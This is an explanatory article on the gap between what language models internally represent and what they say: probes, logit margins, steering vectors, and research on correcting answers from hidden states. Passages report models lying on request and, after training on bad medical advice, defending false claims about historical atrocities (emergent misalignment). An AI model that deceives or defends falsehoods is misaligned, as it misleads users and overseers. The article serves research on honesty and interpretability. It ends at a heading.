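# Should Developers Intervene Internally When a Model Knows Better Than It Says?

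## What does it mean for a model to know better than it says?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer even though the numbers it computes along the way contain signs of the right one. Developers can read those numbers, and they can also change them while the model runs so that it gives a different answer.

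*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, a small, freely downloadable Google model, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, and the right answer is Volvo Buses (plain "Volvo" also counts). But BMW makes an engine with the same name, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. In 1,000 attempts it never produced "Volvo Buses". The researchers had also built a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. They used it to score six candidate answers, adding "Volvo Buses" by hand because the model had not produced it. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first with a score of 0.465, "Volvo" second with 0.080, and "BMW" fifth with 0.024.

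### From text to answer

Gemma, like most current language models, is a transformer, a type of network that processes text through a stack of layers. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from a token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to that token's list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and they call its state at a given layer a hidden state, or activation. LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers with no human-readable labels.

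After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses a sentence about Pluto to show that generating text one token at a time can by itself lead a model into a falsehood. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is a natural choice, because Pluto used to be the smallest planet. Once the word is there, a true ending is hard to find. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is one of the two largest.

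### Reading hidden states and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether an answer is correct, from hidden states. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, θ the list of weights, b a constant and σ the squeezing function. To train the probe in the Volvo example, Gekhman and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly, paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, and fitted the weights so that the probe could tell the two apart. Such a probe is one kind of internal correctness signal, meaning anything that can be read from inside a model and predicts which answer is correct.

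The logit margin, which needs no training, is the difference between the model's raw scores for two possible answers. If YES scores 7 and NO scores 4, the margin is 3 and the model answers YES. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, check 1,200 logical conclusions. Half were valid, and each of the others had a single change that spoiled the meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its margin was always positive and its accuracy was exactly 50 percent. Yet the margin tended to be larger for the valid conclusions.

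AUC measures that tendency. It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The margins of the model that always answered YES had an AUC of 0.89, and a linear probe on its hidden states reached 0.96. A similar count is possible in the Volvo example, where two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The model's own probabilities rank the right answer higher in three of those pairs, and the probe's scores do so in all eight.

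A perfect ranking can still mislead, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their values. The probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465. A developer who used 0.5 as the threshold for a correct answer would have rejected every answer on the list, including the correct one.

The knowledge-answer gap is the difference in accuracy between an internal correctness signal and the model's stated answers. When Villuri and colleagues used their probe to classify each of the 1,200 conclusions, it was right 89.8 percent of the time. The model's answers were right 50 percent of the time, so the gap was almost 40 points.

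Steering goes in the other direction, from reading to writing: it changes hidden states during a run to alter behaviour. The usual way is to add a fixed direction, the steering vector, at some layer while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. If v points from the average hidden state of gloomy text to that of cheerful text, adding it should make cheerful words more likely. An internal correction is steering that aims to bring the model's answer into line with an internal correctness signal. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) do this with two probes in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. One probe predicts the right option, and the other predicts the option the model is about to choose. The method then shifts the hidden state so that the second prediction matches the first.

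A direction that is good for reading a model's internal state may not be good for steering the model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that in a Gemma model, the difference between the average "true" and "false" hidden states was nearly useless as a probe, with an AUC of 0.596, but steering along it still changed the model's behaviour. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse in a small set of trials. It tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including using the probe's own weights, and the outputs changed, but not as intended. So a developer who can see the right answer inside a model may still have no good way to make the model give it.

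### Truthfulness, honesty and "knowing"

An internal correction makes an answer agree with something inside the model, and that is a different thing from making it agree with the world. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, have a word for each. A truthful system says only, or almost only, what is true. An honest system says only what it believes. In logical notation, for any statement S:

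Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)

Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

Suppose a model has picked up from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When a user asks for the capital, it answers "Sydney", which is honest but false, if the model has beliefs at all. If the user then tells it to lie, it answers "Canberra", which is dishonest but true. In a real experiment, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the prompt "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and looked at which word each layer favoured. The lie was already partly formed in the middle layers before the first word of the reply.

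Evans and colleagues would rather enforce truthfulness than honesty, because one can check a statement's truth against the world without first deciding what a system believes. An honesty rule also leaves a loophole, because training that rewards both honesty and some false statement can produce a system that believes the falsehood. Internal correction has a similar weakness, because even a correction that works perfectly will produce a wrong answer if the internal signal favours one.

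In the modest sense that the developer's problem calls for, a model "knows" an answer if someone can read the right answer from its internals by simple means. Villuri and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree. A model knows something to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from the hidden states, and expresses it to the degree that one can predict it from the stated answer. The method must be simple because a large enough classifier could work out the answer by itself, and we would wrongly credit the model. Gekhman and colleagues add the useful requirement that the signal rank right answers above wrong ones for the same question, since a model could detect that "BMW" is wrong without knowing who makes the bus.

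None of this settles whether a model believes anything. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that separates honesty from accuracy, says that evidence for something like beliefs is mounting, but acknowledges that this is still disputed. Probes cannot settle the question, because a probe may use information that the model does not use when generating its answer. For that reason, *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, does not treat its probes' AUCs as evidence that the models had already solved the task internally.

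### Where the idea came from

The research began with a practical worry about whether a model's confidence in its answers could be trusted. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities three early models gave their answers did not match how often the answers were right.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got better results with larger models, of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model propose an answer and then asked it for the probability that the answer was true. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia questions, the largest model made this prediction with an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia and 0.624 on mathematical word problems. The researchers noted that a model might instead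 be learning how hard a question is in general, and nothing about itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports that explanation. It found that Qwen2.5-72B could learn to predict the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B could.

That training relied on answers that someone had already marked right or wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without the marks. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and searched for a direction in the hidden states that gives the two versions opposite verdicts. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of truth that the direction assigns to the two versions, the search minimises, on average over the questions,

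(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the trivial solution of assigning one half to each. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time, a small improvement on the 67.2 percent for the models' own outputs after an adjustment for their bias towards one answer. The results were more interesting for prompts that opened with a series of wrongly answered questions. These prompts had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the reading from its hidden states stayed above 82 percent.

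Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, each marked true or false. They trained a classifier, or probe, on a model's hidden states for five of the topics and tested it on the sixth. It labelled 71 to 83 percent of the statements correctly, depending on the model. When they instead prompted one of the models, OPT-6.7b, to judge the statements itself, with a few solved examples, it did only slightly better than chance. However, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that in some cases probes and direct questions did better on different inputs, so combining the two worked better than using either alone.

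The first well-known correction came the same year. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) shifted a model's hidden states towards "truthful" directions as it generated text.

### The developer's choice

Suppose a chatbot developer finds the Volvo case in its own model. The developer can leave the answer alone, in which case the user reads "BMW".

A developer can override the model's answer by correcting it internally, or by generating many answers and using a probe to select one. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tried the second method in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, with 30 answers per question. Accuracy rose on every task they examined, though they offered the method as a diagnostic tool, not a remedy. In the bus example, the method would select "Volvo" because the model never generates "Volvo Buses".

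Azaria and Mitchell proposed that when the classifier labels a statement false, the system either flag it or delete it and generate another. Flagging an answer requires less information from the signal than overriding it. The probe's score of 0.024 for "BMW" is enough reason to warn the user, even if nobody can tell which answer should replace it.

The developer can instead retrain the model to give the right answer without help at run time. Retraining changes the model's weights, and the model uses the new weights for every other question too.

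## How large is the gap, and where does the right answer get lost?

Whether these remedies are worth the effort depends on how often cases like the Volvo one occur. To find out, Gekhman and colleagues gave about 1,700 questions to each of three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked whom a person had married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represented a musician. The answers are hard to guess, and each question has only one right answer, so marking is simple.

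For every question the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had a larger model mark them, and added the right answer by hand if it had not come up. They then compared scoring methods by counting correctly ordered pairs, as in the Volvo example. For a scoring method S and a question, the model's knowledge K is that count as a share of all right-wrong pairs:

K = (pairs in which S(right) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs)

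Three of the methods were external, meaning they used only the model's output probabilities. One took the probability of generating the answer, another adjusted that probability for the answer's length, and the third asked the model whether the answer was correct and took the probability of the reply "True". The internal method was the probe. The researchers define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal method reaches a clearly higher average K than every external one. In the Volvo example, the "True" method had a K of 5/8, between the plain probability and the probe.

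The probe had a higher K than the best external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. The gap averaged 40 percent but varied widely between models, from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. These are relative figures, so a K of 0.70 against 0.50 would be a gap of 40 percent. The best external method was always the one that asked the model to check an answer, so anyone can recover some of what a model fails to produce by asking it a second question.

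Some facts were much harder to elicit. For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2 percent when the test also required that the model give the right answer a probability below 1 percent.

This limits what a developer can gain by choosing among a model's outputs. Taking the most likely token at each step gave the right answer 21.2 percent of the time, and using the probe to choose among 1,000 samples raised that to 23.7 percent. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy with the probe would have reached 32.0 percent. Most of the possible improvement therefore requires changing what the model generates.

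Orgad and colleagues found larger gains on some kinds of error. They sorted Mistral-7B-Instruct's mistakes on trivia questions by how the model behaved over 30 attempts. If the model usually got a question right, using the probe to choose among its answers added almost nothing. If it mostly repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one, or wavered between the two, the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases. But a probe trained on one task and tested on another rarely did better than the model's own output scores, except when the tasks called on similar skills. A developer therefore can't infer much about the gap on arithmetic from the gap on trivia. Park, Pyun and Jo also found a gap on multiple-choice benchmarks.

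### Losing at the first token

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the point where the right answer is lost. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions, focusing on the first token (a word or word piece) of the answer. A question counted as a failure if another token outscored the right one at the end of the network. For each failure, they checked whether the middle layers had favoured the right token over the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces.

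They read the middle layers with three methods. Depending on the method and the model, the right token was readable in 23 to 42.5 percent of failures. A control probe, trained on randomly assigned answers, passed the same test in 10 to 15 percent. All three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 percent of failures, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the method used.

The last step from hidden state to token is simple enough to take apart. Each token v in the vocabulary has its own fixed list of weights w, and its logit is the product of those weights with the final hidden state h:

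z(v) = h·w(v)

The model picks the right token a over its strongest rival b only if z(a) − z(b) is positive. Ruscio and Thompson pushed the final hidden state along the right token's direction until that token had as much support as in a typical successful answer. This made the right first token win in 83 to 92 percent of failures, while a random push of the same size worked less than 1 percent of the time. The method can't be used to correct errors in practice because it requires knowing the answer beforehand, but it shows that weak support for the right token is enough to account for most of these errors.

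A correct first token often did not lead to a correct answer. For example, a model pushed to start with "John" can still name the wrong John. When the researchers applied the same push during generation, only 30.5 to 38 percent of the failed questions ended with a correct full answer.

Failures were also no easier to correct when the right answer was readable in the middle of the network. In five more models, all from the Qwen3 family, the researchers paired readable failures with unreadable ones that had similar final margins. The push worked less often on the readable failures in every model, by 8 to 31 points, although the difference was statistically clear in only three. A readable answer therefore does not mean that the model was close to giving it.

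Sometimes a model failed on a question in one format but answered it correctly in another. In the eight main models, copying the hidden state from the successful run into the later layers of the failing run corrected the first token in 56 to 89 percent of such cases. Copying a hidden state from a different question did so in 0 to 12 percent. At least for these questions, then, the model could supply the missing support itself when prompted differently.

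### A model that always says YES

Factual questions leave it unclear how much of the gap requires looking inside the model. Villuri and colleagues designed their logic test to find out. They wrote out 30 patterns of argument on 20 topics each, which gave 600 sets of premises, and gave each set one true and one false conclusion, for 1,200 conclusions in total. Most of the edits that made a conclusion false reversed a claim, and a few swapped two things, such as changing "the application builds and the module passes" to "the module builds and the application passes". The model had to reply with one word, YES or NO, so it could not give a rambling or half-finished answer, and there is no doubt about which replies are correct.

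Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES, even when the researchers reversed the order of the two options. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964 on argument patterns it had not seen in training, compared with only 0.759 for a score based on word overlap between the premises and conclusion.

The probe was partly detecting plausibility, since some false conclusions look wrong on their own. With the premises removed, a probe still reached 0.817. But when the false conclusions used the same words as the true one with the roles exchanged, it reached only 0.592 without the premises, compared with 0.915 with them, so the model must have been using the premises in those cases.

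Between the hidden state and the reply stands the logit margin. If the model has to choose one of the two words, the margin settles the matter:

hidden state → margin m → YES if m > 0, otherwise NO

No step can restore information that an earlier step lost, so comparing the stages shows where the verdict is lost. The margin's AUC of 0.887 means most of the information was still present in the model's output scores and was lost only in the last step. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and even the smaller margins of the false conclusions were all positive.

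The model's tendency to agree did not begin with training on human approval. Before that training, the base model already answered YES almost every time, with an offset of 2.6 standard deviations.

### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with the probe to identify the type of failure.

| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What should help |
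|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Moving the threshold, or a prompt that moves it |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | A method with access to hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

The 0.6B model is mostly miscalibrated. It is also slightly concealed, because the probe beats the margin by 0.076. The distinction determines whether internal correction is worth considering. A miscalibrated model needs only output recalibration, which adjusts the scores for the possible answers without changing the hidden states.

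Knowledge that a linear probe fails to find may not be absent, since it could be stored in a more complicated form. The researchers tested the diagnosis of absence with a maze task, in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the model could not identify a false claim from its wording alone. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, and there was little to recover by any means. With two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. That difference of 0.118 is larger than the one on the logic test, so the rule that most of the knowledge reaches the output scores may not hold for tasks a model can only partly do.

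Another failure, which does not fit the table, appeared when the researchers replaced YES and NO with the arbitrary labels A and B. Under one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Moving a threshold cannot fix this, but a developer with some examples with known answers would notice it at once and could reverse the margin's sign.

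### Three repairs without touching the hidden states

If the threshold is in the wrong place, the obvious repair is to move it. Villuri and colleagues replaced zero with a fitted number τ:

YES if m > τ, otherwise NO

They fitted the threshold τ on 29 patterns of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, holding out each pattern in turn. τ was always close to 2.93, so a margin of 3 still meant YES, but a margin of 2.5 now meant NO. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labeled examples, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were true.

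In practice, a developer will rarely know that proportion. The fitted number also depends on the prompt. When it was used on a different phrasing of the question, accuracy was 77 to 83 percent if the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63 to 75 percent if the offsets were two standard deviations apart. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Much of these models' apparent sensitivity to prompts is a shift in the threshold from one prompt to another.

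Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4 percent in much the same way. The average offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, while the margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. This suggests that the examples mainly stopped the model from answering YES to everything and taught it little about logic.

Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering raised accuracy to 90.2 percent, about the same as the probe's 89.8. No threshold on the original margin could reach that accuracy, so reasoning must do more than recalibrate. Villuri and colleagues do not settle what else it does. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, offer some evidence from factual questions, most of which require no reasoning in the ordinary sense. They replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated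 to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard questions still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent, so the extra computation helps even when the text adds no information. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model wrote down related facts that made the right one easier to retrieve. With reasoning, the model also found answers that 100 attempts without it had missed. But if the model makes up some of those related facts, its final answer is more likely to be false.

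Reasoning takes time and money, so a developer may want to use it only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) found that after only four tokens of reasoning, a probe could predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem, with an AUC of 0.84. A developer could use this signal to help decide which questions get more effort, but it does not contain the answer.

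### What happens in larger models

On the logic test, the advantage of looking inside the model shrank quickly with size.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
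| Probe minus margin, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model scored poorly on free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues could recover the verdict from the margin without a probe.

The probe's remaining advantage over the model is small but measurable. The 4B model got 82 conclusions wrong, and the probe judged 52 of those correctly (63.4 percent). Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would get about 41. The probe was right on 95.0 percent of all 1,200 conclusions and the model on 93.2 percent, so letting the probe overrule the model whenever they disagree would fix 52 answers and spoil about 30 that had been right. A developer would want to overrule the model only when the probe is confident, and that requires a probe whose confidence reliably indicates whether it is right.

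These results come from artificial tasks in English and from models of at most 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues did not test whether the same order (answer, then margin, then probe) holds for questions where people may disagree about what is correct. Their simplest repair also can't be applied directly to the Volvo question. A YES-or-NO question needs only one threshold, but an open question has countless possible answers, and no single number would rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" without affecting all the other answers.

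### Why free answers mislead

Much of the earlier evidence for hidden knowledge comes from models that write answers in their own words. Villuri and colleagues also began by asking models to write the conclusion of an argument, and trained probes to predict whether it was correct. They then tested ten features visible in the written answer, such as its length, its format and whether it looked complete. Two frontier models judged correctness under a strict and a lenient standard. For the 4B model on new material, the visible features predicted correctness with AUCs of 0.947 (strict) and 0.970 (lenient), compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes. The models tended to fail by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which can be detected from the text without hidden states.

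The marking was also a problem. An automatic keyword rule passed 15.7 percent of the answers, while the judges, applying the strict standard, passed 5.5 percent. The rule gave partial credit for how an answer looked, so a probe could score well by detecting its appearance.

Orgad and colleagues' results on error detection are vulnerable to this objection, because their probes compared free-form answers to different questions, and automatic rules had graded most of those answers. Choosing among several answers to one question is safer, since all the candidates share that question's difficulty. It is safer still in Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out* study, where the candidates are bare names with few surface features that could reveal which is correct. The finding that a probe can rank a name first even when the model never generated it is therefore less vulnerable than most.

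### Measurements on frontier models

Probing requires access to hidden states, which outside researchers do not have for the leading commercial models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by measuring only the models' behaviour. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available at the start of 2026.

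To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The fact counted as stored if the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts on either task. It counted as known if the model answered correctly in more than half of its attempts on each of four ordinary questions, two following the order of the original text and two reversing it. For example, if the passage names Oasis before the Boardwalk club, a reverse question would be which band played its first show at the club.

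The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when they answered directly. With reasoning switched on, they failed to recall 11 or 12 percent. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited pages and could directly recall 63.3 percent of those. For the most-visited pages, it had stored 99.5 percent and could directly recall 84.6 percent of those.

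This gap looks larger than it would if both measures used the same standard, because a fact counts as stored after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. Still, the scoring doesn't easily explain how the failures cluster. The models recalled fewer facts when questions were reversed, but when given multiple-choice options, they recognised the right answers to reversed questions about as easily as to direct ones, and sometimes more easily.

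Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems available only from hidden states. This agrees with Ruscio and Thompson's rescued prompts. Their work also partly answers the criticism in *LUMOS* (2026) that research on this gap rarely checks what a model saw in training, since developers very probably train on Wikipedia. But a behavioural test cannot show whether a probe on GPT-5 would find the right answer in the cases that reasoning leaves unsolved, where a probe would be most useful to a developer.

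Occasionally the gap is visible in the text the model writes. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes episodes during training in which the model tried to write one word but wrote another, noted the mistake, and then repeated it several times. It usually produced the intended word eventually, but sometimes it stopped and returned an empty answer.

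## Does the internal signal track truth?

A probe learns whatever separates the right answers from the wrong ones in its training examples, which may be something other than truth. Models get easy questions right more often than hard ones, so a probe can score well by detecting how hard a question is. It can also do so by detecting how easily the model recalled an answer. The labels come from people or from sources people wrote, so they match those people's beliefs at least as well as they match the truth. When a prompt gives the model a character to play, the model's hidden states may also contain signs of what that character would say. These alternatives are harder to rule out than the length or format of a written answer. If the probe detects one of them, an internal correction will push answers towards it even when that pushes them away from the truth.

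### Difficulty or self-knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues already suspected that their models might be predicting how hard a question was rather than whether they would answer it correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states add any information about its correctness. They trained probes to predict whether a model such as Llama-3.1-8B would answer a question correctly, using only the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer existed. Some probes used Llama's own hidden state, and others used that of Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-7B for the same question. If the signal reflects only difficulty, another model's hidden state should predict Llama's correctness just as well.

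On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states predicted its success in mathematics no better than another model's hidden states did. On factual questions, only Gemma's own hidden states had an advantage. Gemma's were usually also the best at predicting the other models' success, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

But that comparison was flawed because, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical ones. A probe that picked up private signs of Gemma's success would therefore also predict Llama's. So the researchers scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states were now the better predictor for facts in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, but they still gave no advantage for mathematics.

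The factual advantage is small, closing roughly 5 percent of the gap between the best rival probe and a perfect score. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to the rivals, the advantage remained in all nine combinations but was statistically clear in only seven. The largest advantage, averaged over layers, was 0.034, for Gemma on a set of trivia questions. The published figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 for Gemma's own hidden states and 0.50 for the best rival's. The private part of the signal was therefore barely better than guessing, although questions that divide the models are unusually hard to predict.

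The advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared about a third of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's attempt to retrieve a fact. The difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on the problem itself, so any model can detect it.

Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. Probes on these lists kept 54 to 75 percent of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. The lists leave out what is being asked, so the probes can't be detecting whether the answer is correct, and much of the signal must come from how familiar the names are.

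If a developer only wants to warn users about likely errors, it matters little whether the signal tracks truth or something related, such as the difficulty of the question, and the signal could come from a different model. An internal correction requires a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, because knowing that a question is hard doesn't help choose the answer. Gekhman and colleagues ranked several answers to the same question, which rules out difficulty as an explanation but not ease of recall, since one candidate may be more familiar to the model than another.

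### Recall and confident errors

Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago. This association can help a model say correctly that Obama taught there, but it can also lead the model to say he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) examines whether such errors look different from correct answers inside the model.

In one study, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the connections through which later words take in information from the subject's name, and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", because the model had relied heavily on what it had learned about the subject. Otherwise they called it "unassociated". LLaMA gave 3,506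 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

The model produced associated errors in the same way as correct answers. Early layers built up information about the subject, middle layers carried it to the last word of the prompt, and upper layers turned it into an answer. Unassociated errors depended much less on the subject. The researchers then trained probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, and tested whether the model's probability for its answer could do the same.

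| AUC for separating errors from correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state, LLaMA | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the last hidden state, Mistral | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer, LLaMA | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Probability of the answer, Mistral | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The probe's AUC of 0.69 means that it ranks an associated error above a correct answer about three times in ten. The probabilities don't help, because the models were about as confident in these errors as in their correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, and much less whether what it recalls is true.

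Associated errors are also most common on the subjects people are most likely to ask about. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, associated errors made up 1 percent of LLaMA's answers and unassociated errors made up 94 percent. For the most viewed subjects, the figures were 14 and 34 percent, so nearly three in ten errors were the kind that probes struggle to detect. Refusal training was also less effective for associated errors. LLaMA learned to decline only 33 percent of the questions that led to them, compared with 82 percent of those that led to unassociated errors.

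Part of this result follows from the sorting method, because an associated error by definition depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. To address this, the researchers disturbed the hidden states directly, at the subject and at the last word, and again found that associated errors behaved like correct answers. A more serious limit is that their probes compared answers about different subjects, so they did not test whether a probe can rank "Honolulu" above "Chicago" for the same question. The Volvo case looks like an associated error, since "B58" and "BMW" often occur together. The probe did rank the right answer first there, but one case doesn't show how often that happens.

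A signal that mostly reflects recall will be least reliable on confident misconceptions, because a falsehood the model strongly associates with the subject scores much like a truth. Internal correction may therefore leave the falsehood in place or even reinforce it. The signal works best on guesses about obscure subjects, where the model may have no right answer to be steered towards.

### A signal the model does not use

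In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed 41 to 89 percent of the falsehoods people believed at the time, depending on the model, compared with 3 to 6 percent without the persona. A truth probe's readings for these statements also moved towards "true".

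It would be natural to infer that the persona had changed what the model internally treated as true, and that its answers had followed. Ghosh tested this by removing the truth direction from the hidden states. For a direction v of length 1, the standard way to do that is

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Afterwards, a probe that reads along v gives every statement the same score, while the rest of the hidden state is unchanged. The persona's effect shrank by only 0 to 13 percent, whereas the answers should have moved back towards normal if the later layers had relied on v. For example, if a persona raised the share of affirmed falsehoods from 5 to 65 percent, a 13 percent cut in that effect would still leave the share at about 57 percent. A second probe, at the position where the model produces its answer, tracked the answer closely, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94, but accounted for only 1 to 18 percent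 of the effect.

A signal is readable if someone can predict the answer from it, and the model uses it if changing the signal changes the answer. A signal can be readable without being used, just as a speedometer needle shows a car's speed but holding it still won't slow the car. Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect is real across the four families but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The same information could also remain elsewhere in the hidden state after one direction is removed.

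Researchers can remove a direction from a model's activations to test whether the model normally uses it, or push the activations along that direction to test whether this can change the answer. An internal correction strictly requires only that the push can change the answer. But if the push works with a direction the model doesn't normally use, it must work differently from how the developer expected.

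A larger experiment found that the reading itself may barely change when the model adopts a persona. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B fifteen historical characters to play. For each, they compared falsehoods the character would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have believed that an invisible "aether" carries light. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training the model to speak as a character raised the reading for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model stood by these beliefs 14 percent of the time, and it often retracted them while staying in character.

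The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Ghosh's 41 to 89 percent measures answers rather than probe readings. In both experiments, the model's answers changed much more than the truth signal could explain. But a plausible falsehood can score as nearly half true. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment, the period beliefs ended at 0.43 on the scale, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the character would also have accepted.

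Some training changes the signal more deeply. The same researchers trained Llama on bad medical advice, which is known to make a model misbehave far beyond medicine (emergent misalignment). Readings for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56 percent of its false claims when challenged. The truth direction also rotated, to a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original, where 1 would mean no change and 0 a right angle. A developer who retrains a model can't assume that an old probe still fits it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* similarly reports that models represent character traits such as assertiveness differently depending on the persona, so probes and steering vectors may work less well on personas other than the default assistant.

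### What the labellers believe

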